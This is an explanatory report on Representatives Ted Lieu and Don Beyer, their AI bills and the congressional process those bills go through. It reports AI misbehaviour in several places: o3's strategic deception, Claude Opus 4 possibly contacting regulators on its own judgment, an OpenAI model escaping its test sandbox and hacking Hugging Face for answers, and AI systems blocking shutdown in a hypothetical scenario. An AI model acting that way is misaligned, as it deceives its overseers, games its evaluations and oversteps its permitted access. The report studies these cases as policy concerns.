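# Ted Lieu and Don Beyer on the risks of advanced AI

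## Who Lieu and Beyer are, and how a House bill becomes law

Ted Lieu and Don Beyer are Democratic members of the United States House of Representatives. Lieu represents part of coastal Los Angeles County, and Beyer represents the Virginia suburbs across the Potomac from Washington. Since 2023 both have pressed Congress to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both have more technical schooling than most of their colleagues. Neither had much formal power, because Republicans held the House from 2023 through 2026 and the majority party decides which bills get a hearing and which get a vote.

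### Ted Lieu

Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford University. When TIME profiled him in 2023, only three of the 535 members of Congress had a degree in the subject, though the 2024 election may have changed that count. According to UCLA Blueprint (2023), he first met Chrissy Houlahan at Stanford. She is now a Democratic congresswoman from Pennsylvania and, like Lieu, an Air Force veteran. Lieu served in the Air Force on active duty and then in the Reserves, and retired as a colonel in 2021. Before Congress, he spent eight years in the California legislature.

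Lieu entered the House in January 2015 and went on to hold a series of party posts, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Meet Ted*, a biography updated in August 2026. The Democrats who arrived with him chose him as president of their class. From 2019 to 2022 he co-chaired the committee that works on the party's public message. On November 30, 2022, House Democrats elected him vice chair of their caucus, and they re-elected him two years later. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Lieu named House Democratic vice chair* (2022) ranked that post fourth in the party's House leadership. It gave him a voice in Democratic strategy but no say over the House schedule, which Republicans controlled. In November 2026 he was elected caucus chair, Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026) reported, and he takes over in January.

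### Don Beyer

Beyer took a summer job at a car dealership in 1974 and then spent four decades building his family's company in Northern Virginia. He was lieutenant governor of Virginia from 1990 to 1998 and the Democratic nominee for governor in 1997. President Obama nominated him as ambassador to Switzerland and Liechtenstein in 2009. These details come from the Office of Don Beyer's *About Congressman Don Beyer*. Like Lieu, he is in his sixth two-year term. Leayman (2026), in *DEVELOPING*, reported from the Democrats' rally in Alexandria that Beyer declared victory in his latest race on November 3, 2026.

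Beyer began studying machine learning at George Mason University in 2022, when he was in his seventies. Nover noted in *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school* that Beyer was vice chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. He is now one of its chairs.

Lieu sits on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees. Beyer sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, and on the Joint Economic Committee. He previously served eight years on the Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to his office's *Beyer, Lawler, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*. Neither sits on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of consumer protection, or on Armed Services, which writes the House's yearly defense bill, so for much AI legislation they have had to persuade committees they don't sit on.

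### From introduction to signature

Congress has two chambers, the House with 435 voting members and the Senate with 100. A bill normally becomes law when both pass the same text and the president signs it. Any House member can introduce a bill by submitting it electronically or dropping it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The bill receives a number beginning with "H.R.", and the sponsor usually looks for co-sponsors, who add their names to show support. Because introducing a bill is so easy, it is poor evidence of what Congress will do, though it is good evidence of what the sponsor wants.

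The Speaker, who leads the House, then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any part of it. One committee takes the lead, and each may work only on its own portion. This is awkward for a broad AI bill, which can need several committees at once because AI touches trade, defense, the courts and scientific research.

Most bills never leave committee. A committee receives far more bills than it can study, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, picks which ones to take up. The chair may then call a hearing, where agencies, companies and outside groups testify. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where the committee votes on amendments and then on whether to "report" the bill, or recommend it to the full House. Chairs rarely call a markup unless they expect to win that vote.

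Even after a committee reports a bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether it gets a vote of the full House. They usually bring a bill to the floor in one of two ways. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates the bill for at most 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting to pass it. Otherwise the Rules Committee, on which the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, writes special terms of debate for the bill, and a simple majority can pass it. Members can also force a vote without the leaders' consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. Most petitions don't get enough signatures, because members of the majority have to defy their own leaders to sign.

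Between 2023 and 2026, then, a Democrat's bill needed the cooperation of a Republican chair and Republican leaders. If it came up under suspension of the rules, it also needed dozens of Republican votes. Democrats therefore had a practical reason to recruit a Republican co-sponsor at the start, whether or not they believed in bipartisanship.

A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but ending debate on it usually takes three-fifths of its members, normally 60 votes. A minority can therefore delay a bill that most senators support, a practice called the filibuster. If the Senate changes the House text, both chambers must agree on a single version and pass it.

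The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it seldom does, so members who want a bill to become law usually have to accommodate the president well before the final vote.

All of this has to happen within one Congress, the two-year period between House elections. When a Congress ends, every bill that has not become law lapses. The sponsor can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and starts over, and earlier hearings and votes don't count. Three Congresses matter for Lieu and Beyer's work on AI.

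| Congress | Dates | House majority | Senate majority | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | January 2023 to January 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Joe Biden |
| 119th | January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican | Republican | Donald Trump, from January 20, 2025 |
| 120th | January 2027 to January 2029 | Democratic | Democratic | Donald Trump |

The last row reflects the elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). That is 40 more than a bare majority of the full House and 32 fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if every member votes. Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats before the election and had gained seven by the next morning, with Alaska and Mississippi still too close to call, according to Stanton and Bickerton's *Midterms map shows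 Senate before and after* (2026). Winning both would give them only 56. From January, Democratic chairs will therefore be able to give an AI bill a hearing and a House vote, but to become law it will still need support from some Republican senators and, in practice, from President Trump.

### Committees, caucuses and task forces

Lieu and Beyer have worked on AI through bodies with very different powers. Of these, only the standing committees, the permanent panels to which the Speaker refers bills, have legal authority. They can summon witnesses, investigate how agencies carry out the law, rewrite a bill and report it to the House. Their subcommittees can study and amend a bill, but only the full committee can report it.

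"Caucus" has two meanings in Congress. A party caucus, such as the House Democratic Caucus, consists of all the party's members in the chamber and elects its leaders. An issue caucus is a voluntary club of members with a shared interest. The House has many, including one for the Air Force and another for advancing humanity in space. Issue caucuses have no staff of their own, and the staff contacts listed in the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026) all work for individual members. Issue caucuses also receive no bills and cannot report any.

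Beyer's group, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, is the second kind. It describes its purpose as informing policymakers about AI and its effects by bringing in experts from universities, government and companies. It lists two Democrats as chairs, Beyer and Doris Matsui of California, and two Republicans, Michael McCaul of Texas and Jay Obernolte of California. A caucus chair can educate colleagues and find co-sponsors among them, but has much less power than a committee chair.

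A task force falls between the two. Party leaders create it for a particular job and decide when it ends. In 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with Obernolte as chair, Lieu as co-chair and Beyer among the members. It consulted the standing committees and delivered its recommendations that December, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Because the leaders of both parties back it, such a group has more influence than a club, but it still cannot report a bill. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) reported that, half a year later, Beyer still hoped a number of the task force's proposals would reach the House floor and was unsure whether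 there would be a second task force.

### Why the defense bill carries other measures

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes military programs. Congress has enacted one for every fiscal year for more than six decades, and in January 2021 it did so over President Trump's veto. Because very few bills pass so reliably, a member whose own bill has little chance of floor time will often try to add it to the NDAA.

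The rules allow this. Senators may usually offer amendments on unrelated subjects. The House requires an amendment to be germane, meaning on the same subject as the bill, but the special terms that the Rules Committee writes can waive that requirement. After each chamber has passed its version, a small group of negotiators combines the two. If they use a formal conference committee, neither chamber can amend the result, so members must accept or reject the whole bill. A member who dislikes one clause about AI must then decide whether opposing it is worth voting against a pay raise for the troops.

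The negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber passed, and they tend to drop those that split the parties or annoy the committee with jurisdiction over the subject. An amendment in the House version of the NDAA is therefore not yet law, though sponsors' announcements sometimes make this easy to miss. The negotiators often finish the text in December. In an election year, this falls in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when members who have lost their seats can still vote. The 119th Congress entered that session in November 2026.

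### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and existential risk

A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on foundation models, as Don Beyer's office notes. A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, and the best model of 2023 is far from the frontier in 2026.

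A label whose meaning keeps changing is hard to put in a statute, so people who draft bills use something measurable instead, usually the cost of training the model, the amount of computation used in training, or the developer's revenue. The choice determines which developers the law covers. A developer can calculate the computation before anyone has tested what the model can do, which suits a law meant to apply early, but a computation threshold misses smaller models that better methods have made just as capable. A revenue threshold exempts start-ups and university laboratories, but also any company that has built something powerful and not yet sold much of it.

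*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. For example, a chatbot could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous virus, causing an outbreak that kills thousands of people. Bills differ on how many deaths, or how many dollars of damage, count as a catastrophe.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. For example, AI systems that run much of the economy and the armed forces might pursue aims nobody intended and block every attempt to shut them down, so that people never regain control. Many people who take the first kind of risk seriously are doubtful about the second, and the two also call for different legal measures. Even after a terrible outbreak, courts can punish a negligent company and legislators can tighten the rules. Fines and lawsuits would be useless after an existential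 disaster, so a law against that risk has to work beforehand, through testing, limits on what developers may build, or some means of stopping a system in time.

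## Lieu's case for a federal AI agency

Lieu made his case for a regulator in the New York Times on January 23, 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023) opens with a ChatGPT-written description of autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased automated decisions and devastating cyberattacks. Lieu had asked the chatbot for an attention-grabbing start to an op-ed on regulating AI, and he admitted he was surprised by how well the result matched his own views. He wrote that he was "enthralled" by AI and also "freaked out" by AI that nobody checks.

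### The 2023 op-ed

Lieu's own examples were more ordinary than ChatGPT's. Some of the harm was only disruptive, such as teachers no longer being sure who had written an essay, and deepfakes that looked like real photographs and videos. As an example of harm that could be deadly, he cited a Tesla that stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel on Thanksgiving 2022. The pile-up injured nine people. The car's "full self-driving" feature had apparently malfunctioned, although the exact cause was still uncertain. Lieu also held social media algorithms partly responsible for radicalizing foreign terrorists and domestic white supremacists.

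Lieu gave the most space to facial recognition. The systems that police use are less accurate for people with darker skin, so officers may pick out the wrong person. Private companies had adopted the technology too, including Madison Square Garden, which used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing the company. He warned that without regulation, governments and corporations could know where everyone is and what they are doing.

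Lieu argued from his own experience that Congress could not possibly write a separate bill for every use of AI. In 2022 he had introduced a bill on police use of facial recognition. He and his staff had spent more than two years on it with privacy and technology experts, and he expected to need still more time to gather the votes.

Lieu thought an agency could do better because it moves faster than Congress, employs experts and can reverse a wrong decision. He cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent. Nobody fully understands how a drug's molecules will interact with millions of different people, so Congress created an expert regulator. He thought an AI agency could probably ignore the AI in a smart toaster but not the AI in a car that can exceed 100 miles per hour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes technical standards,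 had already drafted a framework for managing AI risks. Companies were free to disregard it, but an agency could give it legal force.

In the op-ed, Lieu had already decided that the country needed the agency, but he wanted a nonpartisan commission to design it first. The commission would work out how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should regulate and what standards it should apply. Lieu wrote that a jump from almost no regulation to a whole new agency "would not pass Congress", and that AI was still poorly understood.

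### The resolution that ChatGPT wrote

Three days later Lieu introduced House Resolution 66. *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023) described it as the first of its kind in the history of Congress. Lieu had told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and should write a comprehensive resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". ChatGPT returned 168 words, Roll Call (2023) reported, and Lieu told TIME that he did not need to edit them. Such a resolution states an opinion and has no legal force. This one called on Congress to ensure that AI is safe, ethical and respectful of Americans' rights and privacy.

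The resolution's wording mattered less than the fact that ChatGPT wrote it. *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reproduces an interview in which he remarked that it looked like any other resolution. A colleague who had never opened ChatGPT could see that a free program now did work that a congressional aide would otherwise do. The demonstration was effective, but a short statement of general support is about the easiest thing a language model can write, and the resolution gave no evidence about the dangers described in the op-ed.

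### The National AI Commission Act

On June 20, 2023, Lieu introduced the commission bill, H.R. 4223, with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was to introduce a companion bill, according to MeriTalk. The *National AI Commission Act* (2023) provided for a 20-member independent commission in the legislative branch, with each party choosing ten members.

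The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber would appoint three members apiece, for a total of 12. The president would appoint the other eight, but would have to choose four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in the House and Senate. Each member would need a background in at least one of four fields (computer science, civil society, industry and workforce, or government), and no field could supply a majority of the members.

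The commissioners would first have reviewed which government agencies oversee AI, whether those agencies have the capacity to do so, and whether their approaches agree. They would then have recommended any new structures "that may be needed" and considered whether a body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems was feasible. They would also have worked toward binding rules that sorted uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable.

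Lieu's January op-ed said the country needed a dedicated agency, but his bill would have let the commission decide that it did not. When he introduced the bill, he urged members of Congress to "be humble" about how much they did not know, according to his office. His office's later summary of his work, *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence*, kept the softer wording, referring to any new regulatory body "that may be necessary". Leaving the question open probably made it easier for Republicans to sign on.

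Party leaders and the president would have had 45 days to name the members. The commission would have had six months from the last appointment to deliver an interim report with proposals for any urgent action, and another six months to deliver a final report with a full regulatory framework. It would have delivered a follow-up within another year and then closed. If the bill had become law the day Lieu introduced it, the final report would have been due by about August 2024 and the follow-up by August 2025. Federal agencies would have had to answer the commission's requests for information, but the bill included no subpoena power, so companies could have refused. This was a weakness because companies knew far more about their models than the government did.

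The bill went to the House Science Committee on the day Lieu introduced it and did not advance further. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists 11 sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans. The bill lapsed in January 2025. By then House leaders had set up the 2024 task force, whose members did much of the studying that Lieu had wanted outside experts to do.

### Objections to a single agency

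The best argument against Lieu's proposal comes from his examples. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already orders recalls of defective cars, and it understands crashes better than a new AI agency would for years. The FDA has the same advantage with medical products. A separate regulator would either duplicate their work or take it from people who know the industry. The task force that Lieu co-chaired also came to prefer sectoral regulation, which leaves AI in each industry to the agency that already regulates it.

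The reply is that a general-purpose model belongs to no single industry. The same model can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and break into a computer network. By the summer of 2026, the lack of a lead regulator was causing trouble. CNN (2026) reported in August that Washington had not agreed on who should lead AI oversight, and that Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the Pentagon each handled part of it. In June the Commerce Department had used an export control directive, a trade measure, to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline, because officials judged their guardrails too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed for Fox News, Lieu complained that the government had to improvise with a tool not designed for AI emergencies. Such episodes are good evidence that some part of the government should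 be in charge of the most capable models, but they don't justify taking cars and medicines away from their present regulators, and the body in charge could just as well be an office within an existing department.

Critics of a single agency also fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is serious in AI because most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them, and a new agency would have to recruit from the same small pool. Lobbyists would have only one office to win over, and a president hostile to regulation could weaken it with one appointment. Lieu did not discuss any of this in 2023. His bill would have kept industry from dominating the commission, but that protection would have ended with the commission and not covered the agency. The better answer is that existing agencies face the same pressure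 from their own industries, so the objection bears mainly on how Congress should build an agency, for example by limiting staff moves to and from industry or requiring published reasons for decisions.

Another objection is that a commission could delay legislation. Legislators often appoint one when they would rather not decide, and a committee chair who dislikes an AI bill can always propose waiting for the report. Lieu anticipated this. His bill opened by declaring that Congress could still pass AI laws in the meantime, and he told TIME that it could already legislate on "certain discrete problems", such as keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. The declaration would not have been binding. But Congress ignored the bill, and two years after the commission's final report would have been due, it still had not passed a general law on advanced AI. A stronger criticism is that a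 single study of AI goes out of date quickly. The task force's December 2024 report did not discuss general-purpose AI agents because, Lieu later explained, "they weren't really a thing yet". A commission reporting in August 2024 would probably have missed them too. If anything, this favors the permanent agency over the temporary commission.

### How Lieu's view of the danger changed

In his 2023 interviews, Lieu worried mostly about what people might do with AI. He told the political podcast behind The New Republic's *There’s a Lot We Don’t Know* that an algorithm could imitate a person's voice after half an hour of recordings, and would sound exactly like that person after six hours. But he was confident that people could learn to watch for such fakes. He compared existing AI to the steam engine in an interview with TIME, and predicted that within a few years it would be "a supersonic jet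 engine" with a personality. He also wanted to avoid rules that would hold back American companies when other countries had no such rules, unless the American rules were truly necessary.

By June 2025 Lieu's attention had shifted to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. He had an agent submit *AI isn’t just standing by. It’s doing things — without guardrails* (2025) to the Los Angeles Times. The agent found the newspaper's submission requirements, wrote a pitch and sent the article in a few minutes. Lieu later said he had opened a new email account for the experiment because he could not predict what the agent would do with his real one.

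The article drew on the companies' own tests. OpenAI had found that its o3 model sometimes engaged in strategic deception, meaning it deliberately pursued aims its user or developer did not intend. Lieu found this troubling in a chatbot and dangerous in an agent, which could empty a bank account or send the police a fabricated video. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 might contact the press or regulators if it judged its user's actions seriously immoral. Lieu asked whether an agent should behave like a slavishly loyal employee or a conscientious one, but did not answer the question.

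Lieu said at a conference on July 15, 2026, that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had "accelerated much more quickly than I thought possible", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). In his Fox News op-ed a month later, he described a cybersecurity test in which an OpenAI model escaped its sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find the answers. Lieu stressed that the model had no malice and "was just trying to finish its homework". He compared it with sending his son to buy milk with too little money. His son would come home without milk, he argued, but an AI agent fixed on its goal might rob a bank.

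The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running list of his articles and press coverage, includes an op-ed from September 25. In it, he imagined household robots that were helpful but also "depraved", because their makers had trained them on everything humanity has produced, including torture and biological weapons. In 2023 he had mostly described products that failed or that people misused, but the op-ed described capable systems that might do serious harm while working as hard as they could on an ordinary task.

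### Whether he still wants a separate agency

Lieu has moved away from calling for a new regulator even as his alarm has grown. In the 2025 article he asked Congress to make companies disclose their safety tests and to turn the task force into a select committee, a special House committee with its own staff and the power to question witnesses under oath. He did not mention an agency. In April 2026 he and Jay Obernolte introduced a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) emphasized technical standards, research and the government's own use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that his AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown.

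Lieu gave his clearest recent answer on December 1, 2026, when he said at an event in Washington that Congress should set broad standards and principles and leave agencies to carry them out (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). His model was HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. Congress relied on the existing Department of Health and Human Services to write and enforce HIPAA's detailed rules, rather than creating a privacy agency.

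Lieu now favors broad standards that agencies carry out, and all his examples involve existing agencies. As in 2023, he argues that Congress should not write specific requirements that it may soon have to revisit. He has dropped his call for a new agency, at least for now, but does not appear to have renounced the idea. It could return in the bill on AI testing and disclosure that he plans to release before the end of 2026, or in the framework that the House Democrats' commission on AI intends to give Hakeem Jeffries by then. Lieu leads the commission with Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer.

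*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three leading proposals for frontier models: one from Beyer and two colleagues, one from Senator Adam Schiff and one from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. This middle option would make one office responsible for the most capable models without requiring Congress to create a new department.

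### The case for banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas do want a new department, one that would do much more than Lieu proposed. When Sanders announced their bill on September 3, 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The term usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities, but Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it more broadly. The ban would cover any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

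The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would pause work on other advanced AI until a Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced model and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

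The argument for all this is that penalties and recalls would be useless after an existential disaster. Sanders argues that companies whose own leaders acknowledge they are losing control should not be free to make their products more advanced. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set safety limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. Lieu's favorite precedent, the FDA, supports them because it must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. But when Lieu cited the FDA in August 2026, he was thinking of its power to pull contaminated food off the shelves.

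Some people inside the industry agree with the sponsors. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Two employees' views cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, but they make it harder to dismiss the fear as outsiders' misunderstanding.

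The definition is the weakest part of the bill. The day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly equal to a human mind. A ban on systems that "match" human performance could therefore cover a product already on sale. The warning sign about deception could also cover the older o3 model, which worried Lieu in 2025. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but the department would have to decide which systems to pause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously and asked for "a more measured approach".

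A U.S. pause might also let China catch up. The sponsors answer that the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. President Trump would have to negotiate those agreements. In late September, the same week the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Lieu and the two sponsors differ on these points:

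| Question | Lieu in 2026 | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No ban, but systems must obey shutdown orders | Permanent ban |
| Work on the most advanced models | Continues | Pauses until federal safety rules exist |
| When the government can stop a model | Once it exists and poses a catastrophic risk | Before development, and again before release |
| Who enforces the rules | Agencies, with shutdown orders from Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

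These differences rest on a disagreement about whether people can control a system smarter than they are. Lieu thinks they can, and said on CNN in September that companies can train models to keep obeying "no matter how smart they get". He also thinks societies have rarely managed to stop a new technology. Raw Story's *‘Yikes!' CNN anchor alarmed by lawmaker's warning about brewing 'apocalypse'* (2026) reported his joke that if companies were going to build machines nobody could turn off, people might as well go to Bora Bora and wait for the apocalypse. Sanders and Casar could answer him with his own account of the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI had built that test environment specifically to contain the model. Lieu also expects good guardrails to become harder to build as models get smarter.

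Lieu also considers whether a bill can pass. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he said in June in Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a conservative Republican, co-authored his shutdown bill. The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and in the next Congress it would still face a president who says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

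## Beyer's machine-learning studies, warnings and transparency bills

Beyer has focused less than Lieu on which part of government should control AI and more on what companies should disclose about it. His main AI bill would require developers of the largest models to publish how they train and test them. He introduced the first version in December 2023, while working toward a master's degree in machine learning that he had not finished by June 2026.

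### Classes at George Mason

Beyer traces his interest in AI to the early 1980s, when he read about pattern recognition and making sense of large data sets. He told Nover that he enrolled at George Mason because a good school nearby offered the courses, and that he wasn't sure it would work. Partway through, the subject "suddenly became a much bigger topic for the country and the Congress". The Christian Science Monitor's *Part-time student, full-time congressman. Rep. Don Beyer is learning AI*, an Associated Press story from April 2024, reverses this order, with Beyer signing up after questions about regulating AI had emerged. His account fits the dates better, since he started in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

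Around the spring of 2024, Nover asked Beyer what he was learning, and he answered, "Mostly math and coding, so far." A neural network is a very large set of numbers that a program adjusts, step by step, to reduce the network's errors. Beginners normally start with math and coding because they need calculus, linear algebra and probability to understand this process, and programming to try it themselves. Beyer said he was not "a fully trained computer scientist", but thought he had already gained "more than a generalist's understanding" of neural networks and large databases. He also told the Associated Press that coding had changed how he organizes an office and works on legislation, because it trained him to think one step at a time.

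He fits the classes around his full-time job in the House, so four years is not a long time for the master's degree. Most of his classmates are decades younger, and many don't know that he is a congressman. His office called him a part-time student in March and June 2026, so descriptions of Beyer as having completed the degree are premature.

### What Beyer has warned about

Beyer called himself an "AI optimist" in 2024 and again in 2026. At a French-American business summit in 2024, he hoped for medical breakthroughs that would let most people live to 100 and their children to 120. He also hoped AI would help make fusion power practical. He has warned of several dangers, giving some more attention than others.

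Beyer has most often described fairly ordinary harms. When he introduced his transparency bill in 2023, he warned that a biased model could lead to rejected housing or loan applications or to faulty medical decisions, according to Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023). He repeated the warning almost word for word when he introduced the new version in 2026. He told Nover that his main short-run worries were deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. He thinks it fair to expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but people who lose the old jobs may not have the skills for the new ones.

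Catastrophic misuse became more prominent in Beyer's later warnings. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. In *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*, Rep. Don Beyer described the risks from frontier models' cyber capabilities as real and the order as "underwhelming policy". He objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", and that the order created ways to identify a threat but no procedure for responding to one. For example, if officials found that a new model could break into power grids, they could ask the company to delay its release, but the order did not explain what would happen if the company refused.

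The Commerce Department used a much blunter method that same month when it had the two Anthropic models taken offline. ARLnow's *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled* (2026) reported that Beyer, asked by the outlet whether the move was justified and proportionate, instead criticized the administration's overall approach. He evidently wanted a regular procedure, but his criticism did not address when the government should be able to take a model offline.

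Beyer has also taken existential risk seriously, though he has given no probability for it. ARLnow's report on his summit talk, *Bias, deepfakes and “Skynet”-style risks are among Beyer’s AI priorities*, began by describing his view that there was "a slight chance it could doom us all". That wording is the reporter's, so it is poor evidence of how likely Beyer thinks a disaster is. In the talk, he compared a rogue superintelligent AI to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "We have to treat it as real," he said, adding that he sometimes felt his small role on the House task force was to make sure its members didn't forget existential risks. He wanted a new Geneva Convention on AI because China and other countries would keep investing in the technology whatever Congress did.

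He has not always used the term clearly. He told the Associated Press that robots with red eyes would not be coming after people any time soon, but that there were "other deeper existential risks". The story then listed job losses, biased results and deepfakes, none of which would end humanity or human control. It is unclear from the story whether those examples were his.

By September 2026 Beyer was pressing the House to act quickly. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an appeal that he led with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) linked the appeal to growing concern about cyberattacks and national security. Two months later he helped found a second issue caucus, this one to promote AI safety legislation, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides,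 Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Whitesides is a California Democrat, and Moran is the Texas Republican who co-authored Lieu's shutdown bill.

Beyer has been less hopeful about Congress than about the technology. In a talk from the first half of 2026, reported by MeriTalk, he guessed that about 25 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy. He said Congress had failed to deal with climate change, immigration, Social Security and the national debt, and he saw no reason to think it would "magically" do better on AI. In 2024 he had told Nover that Congress was more likely to pass laws on specific problems than one large law like the European Union's AI Act. His transparency bill is an attempt at such a specific law.

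### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Beyer and Anna Eshoo, who also co-sponsored Lieu's commission bill, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* on December 22, 2023. It lapsed when the 118th Congress ended. Beyer reintroduced it on March 26, 2026, as the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

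Both versions would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write detailed rules after consulting NIST, the White House science office and others. Developers would then give some information to the FTC and publish some on their own websites, and the FTC would post substantially similar information on a central site. A developer that broke the rules would face the FTC's usual penalties for unfair or deceptive business practices.

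Both bills define a foundation model in the usual way but add that it generally has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. They differ more in which developers they cover and how much they let the FTC decide.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, if the model could also pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Any one of four triggers: risky capabilities, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10²⁶ operations in training |
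| Items on the disclosure list | The FTC must consider them | The FTC must require them |
| Copyright | A stated purpose of the bill | Not mentioned |
| Open-source models | The FTC considers separate rules | Exempt if "fully open-source" |
| Deadline for FTC rules | Nine months | One year |
| Funding for the FTC | $10 million in fiscal 2025, then $3 million a year | None specified |

The 2023 thresholds were a poor match for the bill's purpose. Thirty thousand users is a small audience for a chatbot, so a modest start-up could have exceeded that threshold. But the bill also applied only to models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, so a very popular model that gave biased advice on loans might not have been covered, even though this was one of Beyer's main examples. The 2026 version raises the user threshold more than 300-fold and makes dangerous capability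 a separate trigger, so a model with enough users is covered whether or not it is dangerous. A leftover clause still lets the FTC update the "number of monthly output instances", a threshold that no longer exists.

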